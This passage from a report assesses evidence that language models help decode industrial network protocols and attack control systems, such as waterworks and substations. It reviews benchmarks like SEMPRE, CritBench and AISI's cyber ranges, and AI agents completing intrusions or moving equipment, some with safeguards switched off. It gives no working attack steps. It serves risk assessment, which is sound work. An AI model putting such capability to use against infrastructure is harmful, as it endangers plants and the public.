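Mirai is the clearest example of flexibility. BinPRE failed on it because the software reads each message twice. SEMPRE scored 0.83, whether or not Xu and colleagues gave it information about the second reading, and found every boundary in 9 of the 10 messages. That is a small sample, though, and Mirai's source code is public.

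Xu and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *BinPRE* (2024), which introduced the tool of that name. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues released only their Modbus messages, so Xu and colleagues had to find or record different messages for the other seven protocols. BinPRE's very low score on S7comm may be partly due to the different messages.

### How well does o3 do alone?

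Without SEMPRE, o3 averaged 0.53 for finding fields on the eight protocols, better than BinPRE's 0.39. This suggests that a person with no specialised tools could get a rough layout of a well-known protocol by asking a model. However, o3's answers were poor on DNP3 and EtherNet/IP.

The S7comm result is puzzling because the paper reports conflicting scores for o3. In the main table, o3 scored 0.80 alone and 0.81 inside SEMPRE, so the tool made almost no difference. But in a pilot study described in the introduction, o3 scored below 0.50. The scores for DNS, the protocol that looks up internet addresses, also conflict, at below 0.50 in the pilot and 0.70 in the table. Both tests used 41 S7comm messages and 50 DNS messages. The pilot and table scores for Modbus and the file-transfer protocol FTP roughly agree.

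Xu and colleagues do not explain the conflict. A language model's answers can vary between runs, but a change from below 0.50 to 0.80 over 41 messages is large. The prompts may have differed, or one set of figures may be wrong. SEMPRE greatly improves on o3 for S7comm if the pilot is right, but adds little if the table is right.

It is also unclear whether o3 received the program trace when it worked alone. If it did not, some of SEMPRE's advantage comes from the extra evidence, and the paper provides no way to separate that effect from the effect of the step-by-step procedure. Only a score obtained without the trace would apply to an attacker who has a recording but no copy of the program.

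### Which parts of SEMPRE matter?

Researchers often remove parts of a system to find out what each contributes, a method called ablation. Xu and colleagues did this with the first ten messages from each protocol.

Looking for messages inside messages made the largest difference to how well SEMPRE recovered the layout. Adding this step to a stripped-down version raised the average F1 score for fields from 0.58 to 0.76, and the EtherNet/IP score from 0.37 to 0.71. The DNS score fell from 1.00 to 0.77. SEMPRE still found every true DNS field, but it also reported false ones.

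When SEMPRE revised the layout after labelling the fields, the average field score did not change, but the average label score rose from 0.56 to 0.62 for types and from 0.58 to 0.74 for functions. This result is modest for a design based mainly on the idea that meaning and layout should improve each other.

With so few messages, small differences are unreliable. The complete system scored 0.32 on FTP in this test but 0.66 in the main one. One of the additional tables also appears to contain a copying error. It covers two more protocols with nested messages, labelled BAC and OPC. For SEMPRE and its reduced version, every figure in those two rows matches a figure for DNP3 or DNS in another table, which supposedly measures the effect of removing a different component. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so neither is good evidence.

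The choice of language model matters more than the paper suggests. SEMPRE's average score for finding fields fell from 0.76 with o3 to 0.58 with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and 0.49 with Hy3, although Xu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable. Both scores are still above BinPRE's 0.39, but switching to DeepSeek removed about half of SEMPRE's lead. On EtherNet/IP, SEMPRE scored 0.42 with DeepSeek and 0.46 with Hy3, no better than AutoFormat. If weaker models lower the scores this much, a stronger one may raise them, but nobody appears to have published results for SEMPRE with a model from late 2026.

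### What do the labels reveal?

SEMPRE's advantage over BinPRE is larger for labels than for layout. It scored 0.72 for field types, compared with 0.14 for BinPRE, and 0.74 for functions, compared with 0.35. The industrial F1 scores are:

| Protocol | Types, SEMPRE | Types, BinPRE | Functions, SEMPRE | Functions, BinPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DNP3 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
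| EtherNet/IP | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| S7comm | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

BinPRE scored zero for types on DNP3 because its multiple answers were scored strictly, but on S7comm it had found almost no correct fields to label. For functions on EtherNet/IP, another table in the paper lists 1.00 for both tools, but that figure measures only precision. BinPRE's few labels were all correct, but it found only 10% of the functions it should have found.

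SEMPRE uses the same vocabulary as BinPRE, with six functions and five types: static, integer, group, bytes and string. Many fields fit none of the functions, so only 35% of the fields in the whole collection have a function in the answer key. For Modbus, 100 of 378 fields have one, an average of two per message. The perfect Modbus score therefore covers only about a quarter of the fields and leaves out the part of each message an operator would care about most.

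In the waterworks reply, a perfect answer would label the 2 as a length and the 8 and 102 together as an integer. It would give the tank level no function, because the vocabulary has no term for a measurement. Xu and colleagues expect labels to be easy to add, since the model has already learned many more. They did not test this, and a longer list would make mistakes more likely. The message may contain nothing to help a model choose between "temperature" and "pressure" for a two-byte integer.

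### Studies of proprietary protocols

All eight protocols in the main test are public, so o3 may simply have memorized their layouts. Xu and colleagues examined this possibility by telling the model to ignore prior knowledge and by testing it on three obscure protocols. Tests on proprietary industrial protocols would be more useful, but they are rare. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies published up to July 2026, on tasks ranging from recovering readable code to explaining in plain language what a program does. Only one study gives a model raw bytes as input.

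That study, which Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) published in *Information Fusion*, deals with proprietary industrial protocols and is the closest match to the closed fieldbus problem. According to Hu and colleagues, it tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from May 2025, on a proprietary industrial benchmark. The model received raw protocol data together with protocol knowledge combined from several sources.

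A proprietary benchmark's answers are less likely to be in a model's training data, but the benchmark is harder for outsiders to check. A good result could also depend heavily on the additional knowledge the researchers supplied, which an attacker without industrial experience may not have or know where to find. Hu and colleagues describe the set-up, but that is not enough to compare the study's accuracy with SEMPRE's.

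The review also covers MALPRE, a tool for working out the protocols that malicious software uses to communicate with its operators. Its developers, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2025), used Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024. They gave the model selected pieces of the malware's code and a decompiled version, an approximate reconstruction of the source code. As with Yang and colleagues' work, the review describes the set-up but gives no basis for comparing accuracy. Malware analysts normally have a copy of the program, since it is on the infected machine, whereas somebody outside a waterworks usually has no copy of its controllers' firmware.

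Hu and colleagues report that human experts took part in the analysis in about a fifth of the studies, for example by writing specialised prompts or correcting the model's output. The results of those studies measure the model and the expert together, so they may be a poor guide to what a beginner could achieve with the same model.

The largest test on proprietary protocols used Android apps. In *LLM-Driven Automation of Reverse Engineering for Proprietary Network Protocols* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, an AI agent with program-analysis tools reproduced human experts' findings on five of six protocol families. The thesis then applied the agent to 108 apps and examined 63 proprietary protocol implementations in depth, counting 61.9% of these as successes. In about half of the successes, the agent could decrypt the recorded messages. In the rest, it reconstructed the protocol without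 recovering the messages' contents. Deliberately obscured code and software that resists monitoring caused many of the remaining difficulties.

This is good evidence that an agent can work out a protocol that is not public. But anyone can download an Android app, which includes the code that reads and writes its messages, and the thesis does not test what an agent could do with only a recording.

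Other researchers have used models to study the order in which a protocol's messages must arrive. *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine from the Protocol* (2024) reports precision above 90% on six implementations. But its method requires the source code, which a manufacturer that keeps its protocol secret is unlikely to publish.

### Newer models and errors that are hard to notice

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, in which Leith (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 on the messages that an iPhone exchanges with Apple's location services. These messages use protobuf, a compact format that identifies fields by number. A separate file called a schema gives each field's name and type, much as a DBC file does for a car. Apple does not publish its schemas.

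The models had to use Apple's compiled software to reconstruct the schemas for 17 kinds of message, without seeing any traffic. Including the messages nested inside them, the schemas had 7,788 fields. A field counted as correct only if its number, type, name and position were all right. Claude got 86% of the fields right and GPT Sol got 75%.

Most of the failures came from a few mistakes. When a model misidentified a message near the top of the structure, it also lost every field inside that message. These lost fields account for 730 of Claude's 1,069 failures and 1,725 of GPT Sol's 1,980. Excluding them, Claude made 339 errors and GPT Sol made 255, or about 4% and 3% of all the fields.

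The more serious problem is that the wrong schemas looked plausible. In the recorded traffic, only one error caused decoding to fail outright, while the others lost data or produced wrong values without warning. For example, Claude chose the wrong integer type for one field, so −5 would appear as 9. An equivalent mistake at the waterworks would put a believable but false number on the operator's screen.

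Comparing the output with real traffic catches few of these errors. In the schemas that Leith could check this way, only about 11% of the fields appeared in the recordings. Both models were about 95% correct on those fields, but nearly 90% of the fields they got wrong never appeared in the traffic. An industrial recording could give the same false reassurance about rarely sent messages, such as alarms.

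Leith got much better results by having Claude write a program to extract the schemas. Claude wrote all of its roughly 21,000 lines. Leith compiled test software with known schemas and required the program to recover them exactly. Where the program disagreed with the models about a field's type, checks of Apple's software showed that the program was right in all 413 cases. It also processed the whole collection in about two minutes, while the models had taken roughly five days to process only part of it.

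This division of labour resembles Falch's demonstration on cars, in which Claude wrote the scripts and the scripts did the calculations. It may be the most useful way for a programmer to use a model, but it depends on having a way to check the result. Leith had to work out Apple's standard way of building these messages before making realistic test software. Someone working on an unfamiliar fieldbus would need to realise that an equivalent check was necessary and then find one.

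Apple's software is also a favourable case in some respects. It follows the same template for each message and retains internal variable names, which can reveal field names. Firmware in an industrial controller may have neither feature.

### Which gaps do these studies test?

The studies mainly test message layout, and they provide fairly strong evidence that a language model can improve on older tools at this task when it has access to a program that reads the protocol. For its four industrial protocols, SEMPRE used open-source programs that run on an ordinary computer. Nobody had to extract firmware from a locked cabinet or get past encryption, so the scores exclude what may be the hardest part of the job. They are also weak evidence of how much a model would help someone who has only a recording.

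The tests of field meaning are shallower. SEMPRE's labels distinguish a length from a checksum, but not a tank level from a motor temperature. SEMPRE is also limited to whole bytes, which makes it a poor fit for CAN. That limit comes from the tracing software that Xu and colleagues took from BinPRE, so a better language model alone would not remove it. Leith's models recovered names that were far more specific, but largely because Apple's programmers had left those names in the software.

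None of the studies with published scores tests the point map or process knowledge. A model could reach an F1 score of 1.00 on every industrial protocol here without identifying which register belongs to the north tank. To test whether a model can work out the point map, researchers would have to give it evidence about a particular site, such as PLC programs, operators' screens or sensor records, and check its answers against the real map. To test process knowledge, they would need a plant, or at least a realistic simulation of one, in which a wrong answer has physical consequences.

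## Do the published tests show decoding or recall?

Researchers need the right answers to score a decoder, so they usually test on protocols with a published specification. A language model was probably trained on that specification. When it gives the correct layout of a Modbus message, it may have inferred the layout from the evidence, or it may have recognised Modbus and recalled the layout. Only inference would help with a protocol that has no public description.

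This problem, called contamination, occurs when a model's training data contains a test's answers or the specification behind them. SEMPRE's main test is very vulnerable to it. Xu and colleagues took the test's answers from the official specifications and checked them against Wireshark, a free program that decodes common protocols. For six of the eight protocols, even the test messages came from recordings that anyone can download.

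In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found signs of contamination in more than a fifth. When they added 20% of the test data to a model's fine-tuning (extra training on a specific task), its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Ordinary training on a protocol's specification could have a smaller or larger effect, depending partly on how many copies of the specification are online.

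### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Xu and colleagues tried to measure the effect by changing SEMPRE's prompt. They told o3 not to use background knowledge of the eight protocols and to work only from the message and the program trace. SEMPRE's average score for finding fields fell slightly, from 0.76 to 0.72. Its scores for labels fell much further, from 0.72 to 0.45 for types and from 0.74 to 0.43 for functions.

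Taken at face value, these results suggest that SEMPRE finds fields mostly from evidence but relies heavily on memory to label them. That is plausible, because a trace shows which bytes a program reads together but often leaves their purpose unclear. The field scores for the industrial protocols are:

| Protocol | SEMPRE, normal prompt | SEMPRE, no-knowledge prompt | o3 alone, normal prompt | o3 alone, no-knowledge prompt |
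|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| DNP3 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| EtherNet/IP | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| S7comm | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| All eight protocols | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

SEMPRE's average fell only slightly because its score on HTTP, the protocol for web pages, rose from 0.60 to 0.85, and HTTP supplies about a fifth of the fields. Without HTTP, the average would have fallen from about 0.81 to 0.69. On DNP3, SEMPRE fell below BinPRE with the new prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the large part of the trace they had to leave out.

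The averages for labels are also doubtful. The type scores for the eight protocols have a mean of 0.56, or about 0.58 if weighted by the number of fields, and neither is close to the reported 0.45. EtherNet/IP is the likely cause, because its label scores in this comparison also conflict with the paper's main results. If the reported averages are right, the EtherNet/IP labels must have become much worse than its row shows.

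The most striking change is in the S7comm score of o3 working alone, which fell from 0.80 to 0.18 when the prompt told it not to use prior knowledge of the protocol. It looks as if o3 had relied on recall and then followed the instruction. But o3 scored below 0.50 on S7comm in the pilot study even with the normal prompt, so the real fall may be much smaller. SEMPRE's score on S7comm did not fall, perhaps because the trace made up for the missing knowledge, or because the model used that knowledge anyway during SEMPRE's many steps.

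This control is questionable, partly because the prompt lists all eight protocols by name, which gives the model a short list of what the message could be. Xu and colleagues cite the fall in o3's scores as evidence that the instruction works, but the scores could also have fallen because the model made less effort or avoided a correct layout that looked too much like S7comm. Some scores rose when o3 worked alone, from 0.27 to 0.36 on DNP3 and from 0.70 to 0.87 on DNS, which is hard to explain if the only change was a loss of useful knowledge.

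There is also direct evidence that models don't fully obey such instructions. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of an item, such as a food supplement. The researchers invented a counterpart with a similar name for each real item, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. When they asked two of the models whether the respondent knew the real items, each model answered no all 96 times. Yet across five models, real items with favourable facts about them were rated 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale.

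The effect is small, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the names might explain part of it. Rating a supplement is also very different from decoding a message. But the experiment shows why researchers can't rule out contamination by asking a model whether it recognises a protocol.

The ideal control would be a model trained from scratch on text that never mentions the protocol, but nobody is likely to retrain a leading model for one test. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), a paper on detecting suppressed knowledge in models, takes the more practical approach of using invented subjects, which no model can have read about.

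### Three obscure protocols

Xu and colleagues also tested SEMPRE on KTP, CCN and Xfer, three little-known protocols from GitHub, a public site for sharing code. They ran the programs and recorded 26 messages themselves, so the messages were new to the model even if the code was not. The F1 scores for finding fields are:

| Protocol | Messages | SEMPRE | o3 alone | BinPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTP | 9 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
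| CCN | 8 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Xfer | 9 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Reported average | | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

All three averages are close to those for the eight well-known protocols. This suggests that memorised specifications add little to the layout scores, although SEMPRE did worse than o3 alone on KTP.

SEMPRE's average score for labelling types was 0.43, about the same as with the no-knowledge prompt, but its average for functions was 0.77, slightly higher than on the well-known protocols. If it had needed a memorised specification to label functions, it should have done badly on these three protocols. But they may be easy, or the no-knowledge prompt may have lowered the earlier scores for some other reason. Only 57 fields have a function in the answer key, too few to settle the matter.

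Code on GitHub doesn't strictly count as unseen. Evertz and colleagues list GitHub as a usual source of training data, and the Xfer code dates from 2022, about three years before o3's release. The source code also contains everything a specification would. Still, a model is much less likely to have memorised one obscure project than a protocol described on thousands of web pages.

A model could also benefit from having seen similar projects. Judging by their names, the KTP and CCN projects are custom protocols for basic network communication, a common programming exercise. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026), a review of AI tools for analysing compiled programs, warns that separately collected programs often share functions, libraries or templates. The GitHub test makes it unlikely that o3 recited the exact layouts, but it doesn't show how SEMPRE would perform on an unusual design.

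### Recall in other security tests

Researchers have studied recall more closely in capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string called the flag. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked models for the flags of reverse-engineering challenges without giving them the programs to analyse. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a relatively easy public collection. For 25.9%, its answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. On the harder NYU-CTF collection, no model produced an exact flag, and none had partial matches on more than 3.3% of the challenges.

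Benkraouda and colleagues then renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, without changing the programs. They reran three models on the challenges each had already solved. On picoCTF, each model still solved at least 95% of them. On NYU-CTF, the share that a model now failed ranged from 8% for Opus 4.7 to 30% for GPT-5.

If the models were relying on recall, we would expect the opposite, since picoCTF was the collection they remembered. Luck may explain part of the loss. The reruns included only challenges that had been solved on the first attempt, and a model that solves a hard challenge once may fail the second time even if nothing has changed. Rerunning the unchanged challenges would show how much of the loss came from the new wording.

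Publicly available answers don't always raise scores. *AICrypto* (2025) tested models on 150 cryptography challenges, 85 of which had official solutions online. The models tended to do worse on those 85 than on the other 65, and *AICrypto* concludes that contamination did not meaningfully inflate their scores. The comparison could miss an effect if organisers are more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, or if unofficial solutions exist for the other challenges.

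These results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in protocol tests. The layout of a Modbus message should be much easier for a model to recall than a flag, because the layout appears in manuals, tutorials and source code, while a flag is an arbitrary string that may appear on a few web pages.

### Invented protocols

The surest way to rule out a memorised specification is to invent a protocol and keep it private. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) did this for SRE-Bench, a set of 19 original programs. Four of the programs, each written in a different programming language, use an encrypted network protocol. They probably share one protocol, because the paper describes them as ports.

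An AI agent receives a compiled program and five partial recordings of its traffic, but no specification. It must write software that communicates correctly with a test server, which awards up to six points according to how much of the protocol the software handles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.88 points and its newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.84. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 3.05, and the older GPT-5.5 averaged 1.42.

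These averages exclude runs that could not be graded, often because a model refused the task on safety grounds. Across the whole benchmark, only 181 of GPT-6 Astra's 262 runs could be graded. In a separate test without safeguards or a spending limit, it completed every task for 88% of the benchmark's program versions on a single attempt.

This is the best published evidence that current models can decode a protocol they have never seen. Recall of a specification can't explain the scores, because no specification was public. The models could still draw on general knowledge, since the protocol's encryption follows the structure of standard designs. The test is still fair, because the designers of real protocols borrow from standard designs too. As with SEMPRE, the agent had a program to analyse, so the scores don't apply to an attacker who has only a recording.

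The main drawback is the amount of expert work required, which was more than 5,000 hours for the only 19 programs in Spence and colleagues' benchmark. An invented protocol also reflects its designers' ideas about what makes decoding hard. SRE-Bench includes decoy features meant to waste an agent's time, whereas a fieldbus may be confusing because several generations of engineers have added to it. None of the benchmark's programs controls a physical process.

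Keeping the test private also takes continuing work. Spence and colleagues don't release the programs, but offer to run other researchers' models on them. They also replaced the names of some important algorithms in the paper, in case future models train on it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated security testing, describes how the company XBOW commissioned original challenges and kept them confidential until it released the benchmark. After that, new models could train on them.

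### Altered protocols

An easier option is to alter a known protocol, for example by moving some of its fields. A model that only reproduces the published layout will get those fields wrong, but a model that recognises the original can still use recall for everything that hasn't changed.

Spence and colleagues tested a comparable shortcut with file compression. They changed about 200 lines of gzip, a widely used public program, and asked models to work out the new file format. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on all eight compiled versions, for less than $3 and in about ten minutes each. On an original compression program, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three. The average cost rose to between $24 and $32, and the time to more than an hour and a half.

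Spence and colleagues conclude that the altered gzip was easy for the models because it was familiar. However, the program written from scratch was also far more elaborate, with several compression methods and error correction. A third program, also written from scratch but only about 1,100 lines long, was just as easy for the models as the altered gzip. The comparison therefore doesn't separate familiarity from complexity. That would take an unfamiliar program about as complex as gzip.

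Altered protocols may be realistic tests, because some manufacturers add private messages to a public standard. An attacker could well meet a protocol that is mostly public. A good score on an altered protocol would be relevant to that case but would be weak evidence about a fully closed fieldbus.

### Private protocols and private layouts

Real vendor protocols, used under an agreement with the manufacturer, would be the most realistic control. They would test the same ability as invented protocols if no documentation had leaked. Such tests are difficult to arrange because, as Hu and colleagues note, good reverse-engineering data is often scarce, sensitive or legally restricted. They are possible, however, since Yang and colleagues used a proprietary industrial benchmark. A manufacturer could adopt SRE-Bench's arrangement and run models on request without releasing its protocol.

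The Princeton thesis on Android apps tested an agent on real protocols. The agent reproduced most of the experts' earlier findings, but if those were public, they may have been in the model's training data. The thesis then examined protocols that had no expert analysis to compare against. Decryption can partly replace that comparison, because a wrong method is unlikely to produce readable text. *LLM-Driven Automation of Reverse Engineering for Proprietary Network Protocols* reports that 93.3% of the cases the agent had classed as decryptable from recorded traffic were decryptable.

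Industrial sites also use private data layouts inside public protocols. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWaT, a water treatment system built for research. Wireshark can decode the standard EtherNet/IP fields in SWaT's messages, but it shows the part with the sensor readings as one undivided block. The layout of that block depends on how engineers configured the controllers.

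One such block is 129 bytes long. It has 128 gaps between neighbouring bytes, and each gap may or may not be a boundary, so the number of possible layouts is

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A model that has memorised the EtherNet/IP specification still has to choose among possible interpretations of the traffic. Sheng and colleagues use a search algorithm and the plant's stored measurements, so their results don't measure what a language model can do. But similar traffic from a site that has never released its data would be a good test of a language model.

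Another option is to make recall irrelevant by supplying the information a model might otherwise remember. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for security testing, gives every model the vulnerability information each task requires, so the task measures how well the model applies it. A protocol test could likewise supply the Modbus specification and score only the point map.

### When recall helps an attacker

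A correct layout is equally useful to an attacker whether the model recalled it or inferred it. If the waterworks uses Modbus and a model can recall the format, the attacker has less to learn. A test that removed all recall would therefore underestimate the model's help with published protocols, which dominate Jansson's count of new equipment.

But recall produces uplift only if people without the model would lack the information or take longer to find it. Anyone can download the Modbus specification, and Wireshark decodes the format for free, so a model's recall of it adds little to a programmer's chance of success. Recall could help more when the information is public but hard to find, as with the code for Xfer. None of these studies measures that benefit.

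Recall can also mislead. If a PLC uses a private extension of a standard protocol, a model may recognise the standard and apply its published layout to bytes that do not follow it. The result could look plausible, as the wrong schemas did in Leith's test.

It would therefore be more useful to score published and unpublished protocols separately than to average their scores. A high score on Modbus is relevant to an attacker whose target uses Modbus, whether or not the model remembered the format, but it is much less relevant if the target uses a closed fieldbus.

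## How do AI agents perform on industrial systems in tests?

An attacker who has decoded a protocol still has to reach the equipment and make it do something harmful. Researchers and security companies have begun to test whether AI agents can carry out these steps. An agent in such a test is a model combined with a scaffold, the software and tools that let the model run a command, see the result and choose what to try next.

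Most of these tests use published protocols or involve no decoding, so they are better evidence of what an agent can do once it understands the messages than of whether it could decode them. The tests also differ so much in design that a score of 90% in one may be less impressive than 30% in another.

### Live tasks with and without protocol tools

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) is the most detailed public test. It gave five language models 81 tasks, mostly about IEC 61850, a published standard for digital substations. A substation connects power lines and changes the voltage between them. In a digital one, the measuring devices, the breakers that cut the current and the protective relays that detect faults communicate over a network. Keppler and colleagues work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and were funded by two German research bodies, the Helmholtz Association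 and KASTEL Security Research Labs.

IEC 61850 leaves much less to work out than Modbus. It prescribes names for common functions, such as overcurrent protection, and each substation has configuration files that describe its devices. An agent that knows the standard can read much of the point map from these files, whereas a Modbus register is identified only by a number. CritBench therefore involves no undocumented protocol, and even its hardest tasks are easier in this respect than finding the tank level at the waterworks.

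Thirty of the tasks use configuration files from real hardware. An agent may have to count the protection functions in a relay, for example, or find an unauthorised change between two versions of a file. Another 30 use recorded traffic, and the harder ones require the agent to recognise the same device in two recordings. In the remaining 21, the agent communicates with a live simulated device and may have to change a setting or operate a breaker. When a task involves such a change, a program checks the device's internal state, so an agent cannot pass by wrongly reporting success.

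Keppler and colleagues ran the tasks with and without CritLayer, a set of tools that they wrote for industrial protocols. Without CritLayer, the models relied almost entirely on a general-purpose command line. The scores on the live tasks were:

| Model | Without CritLayer | With CritLayer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 38.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 51.4 |
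| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 56.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 17.3 |

For GPT-5.1, the gain equals about eight more tasks completed out of 21. A CritLayer tool turns a simple request, such as reading a value, into a correctly formed message and returns the reply in an organised form. The model no longer has to construct the message or guess at commands, and it can work without its own knowledge of the protocol because the programmers built theirs into the tool.

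The tools made more difference than the choice of model. Without CritLayer, Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), had the lowest score of the five models. With CritLayer, it scored well above what GPT-5.1 did without it. A model's score may therefore depend heavily on the scaffold it was tested with.

It is less clear what the tools contributed. They did not improve GPT-5.1's score on the configuration files, which was 95.7% without them and 94.7% with them. Keppler and colleagues conclude that the models already know the standard's terminology but have trouble applying it to a live system. The scores are consistent with this, but tools can also help by preventing formatting mistakes, and a list of available tools shows the model which actions are possible. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a third condition in which the model receives a manual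 for the protocol but no tools.

The models also got some knowledge from their instructions. One of the sample prompts for the traffic tasks explains the standard's abbreviations for status, measurement and control data. Someone with no industrial background would not know to include this, though they could ask a model to explain the abbreviations.

Without enough support, agents often tried to change values that a device only reports, and they had trouble with a protocol that requires messages in a strict order. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 tended to repeat themselves when a tool returned unfamiliar binary data or failed without an error message. An agent working on a closed fieldbus would probably encounter both problems often.

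An attacker who can code but lacks industrial knowledge would find it hard to write CritLayer from scratch. They might not have to, because Keppler and colleagues have released their code, and a newer model may be able to write similar tools for any published protocol. For a closed fieldbus, nobody could write the tools until somebody had decoded the messages. CritBench's higher scores therefore give a rough idea of what an agent could do once the messages were decoded, but don't show whether it could decode them.

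The paper concludes that performance declines on live tasks. Its table supports this for runs without CritLayer, but with CritLayer, GPT-5.1 did better on the live tasks than on the files or the recordings. The paper's headline figure for GPT-5.1, 86.4% across all tasks, falls between the model's overall scores without CritLayer (82.5%) and with it (95.1%). The headline figures for Qwen3.5 and GPT-5 nano also fall between their two scores. These figures probably pool runs with and without CritLayer, which would make them hard to use as a measure of either.

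CritBench has no physical process behind it. Its simulated device runs open-source software, which Keppler and colleagues acknowledge is no substitute for research on manufacturers' own firmware. An agent can pass a task by changing the recorded state of a breaker without knowing how the change would affect a power grid. The tasks are also short. GPT-5.1's median run took 25 seconds and cost about three cents. That model dates from late 2025 and almost reached the maximum score on the live tasks, so the benchmark leaves little room to measure how much better the models of late 2026 are.

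According to Anthropic, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also gave Claude a scaffold with some ready-made specialised tools. They had it re-enact attacks on a cyber-physical model of a water treatment plant, a defensive exercise known as adversary emulation. The laboratory estimates that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. It made this estimate without a control group, and specialists had prepared the tools. The estimate would not apply to a waterworks whose protocol nobody had decoded.

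### From the office network to the controls

An attack on a real plant usually has to succeed at several steps in a row, and the early ones tend to involve ordinary computers. Researchers can test the whole sequence on a cyber range, an isolated simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

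In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a model had completed Cooling Tower for the first time. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model AISI had already tested, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But the successes do show that a model can complete the sequence without a person's help.

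The conditions favoured the agents, which began with access to the network. AISI noted in July 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. However, the agents could use at most 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and AISI expects that a higher limit would have improved the results.

AISI's post does not specify which protocols Cooling Tower uses or how many of its seven steps involve industrial equipment. This matters because an agent can fail an industrial range on steps that don't require industrial knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it got stuck on the ordinary IT steps, not on the control system, so its failure is not evidence that it lacked industrial knowledge. Similarly, a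 later model could do much better on Cooling Tower only because it is better at breaking into office computers.

Later models have done much better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

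*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it is not an industrial range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in a median of 15.4 hours at a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents received only an objective, and part of the work was protocol analysis. They formed hypotheses about the services they met, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

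This way of working would be useful on an unfamiliar fieldbus, so Zero Energy is relevant here, but only as indirect evidence. Its network had no industrial equipment and ran well-known business software, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Zorz also notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. No published result appears to show how GPT-6 Astra or any other model from late 2026 performs on Cooling Tower.

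Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and government contractor, tested AI models on physical equipment in its isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios. They started from a breach at the edge of the network and reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also found ways around obstacles and moved equipment within minutes.

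Taken at face value, this is the most worrying result of the group, because the agents produced a physical effect. It deserves some caution because "unfamiliar" could mean that the models had no description of this particular plant, or that its protocol had no public specification. The second would be a much harder test, since an agent that finds standard Modbus devices in a plant it has never seen still knows how to read their messages.

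Moving equipment also requires less process knowledge than causing a chosen kind of damage. At the waterworks, an agent could start a pump without knowing whether the tank was nearly full. Harm might still follow, by luck or because the process is fragile, so the movement alone is weak evidence that the agent understood the plant.

If agents meet every objective, a test also can't measure how far they exceed the level it requires or detect any improvement in the next model. A second test would be more useful if it kept the same objectives but gave the agents less information about the plant.

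### Attack plans and competition puzzles

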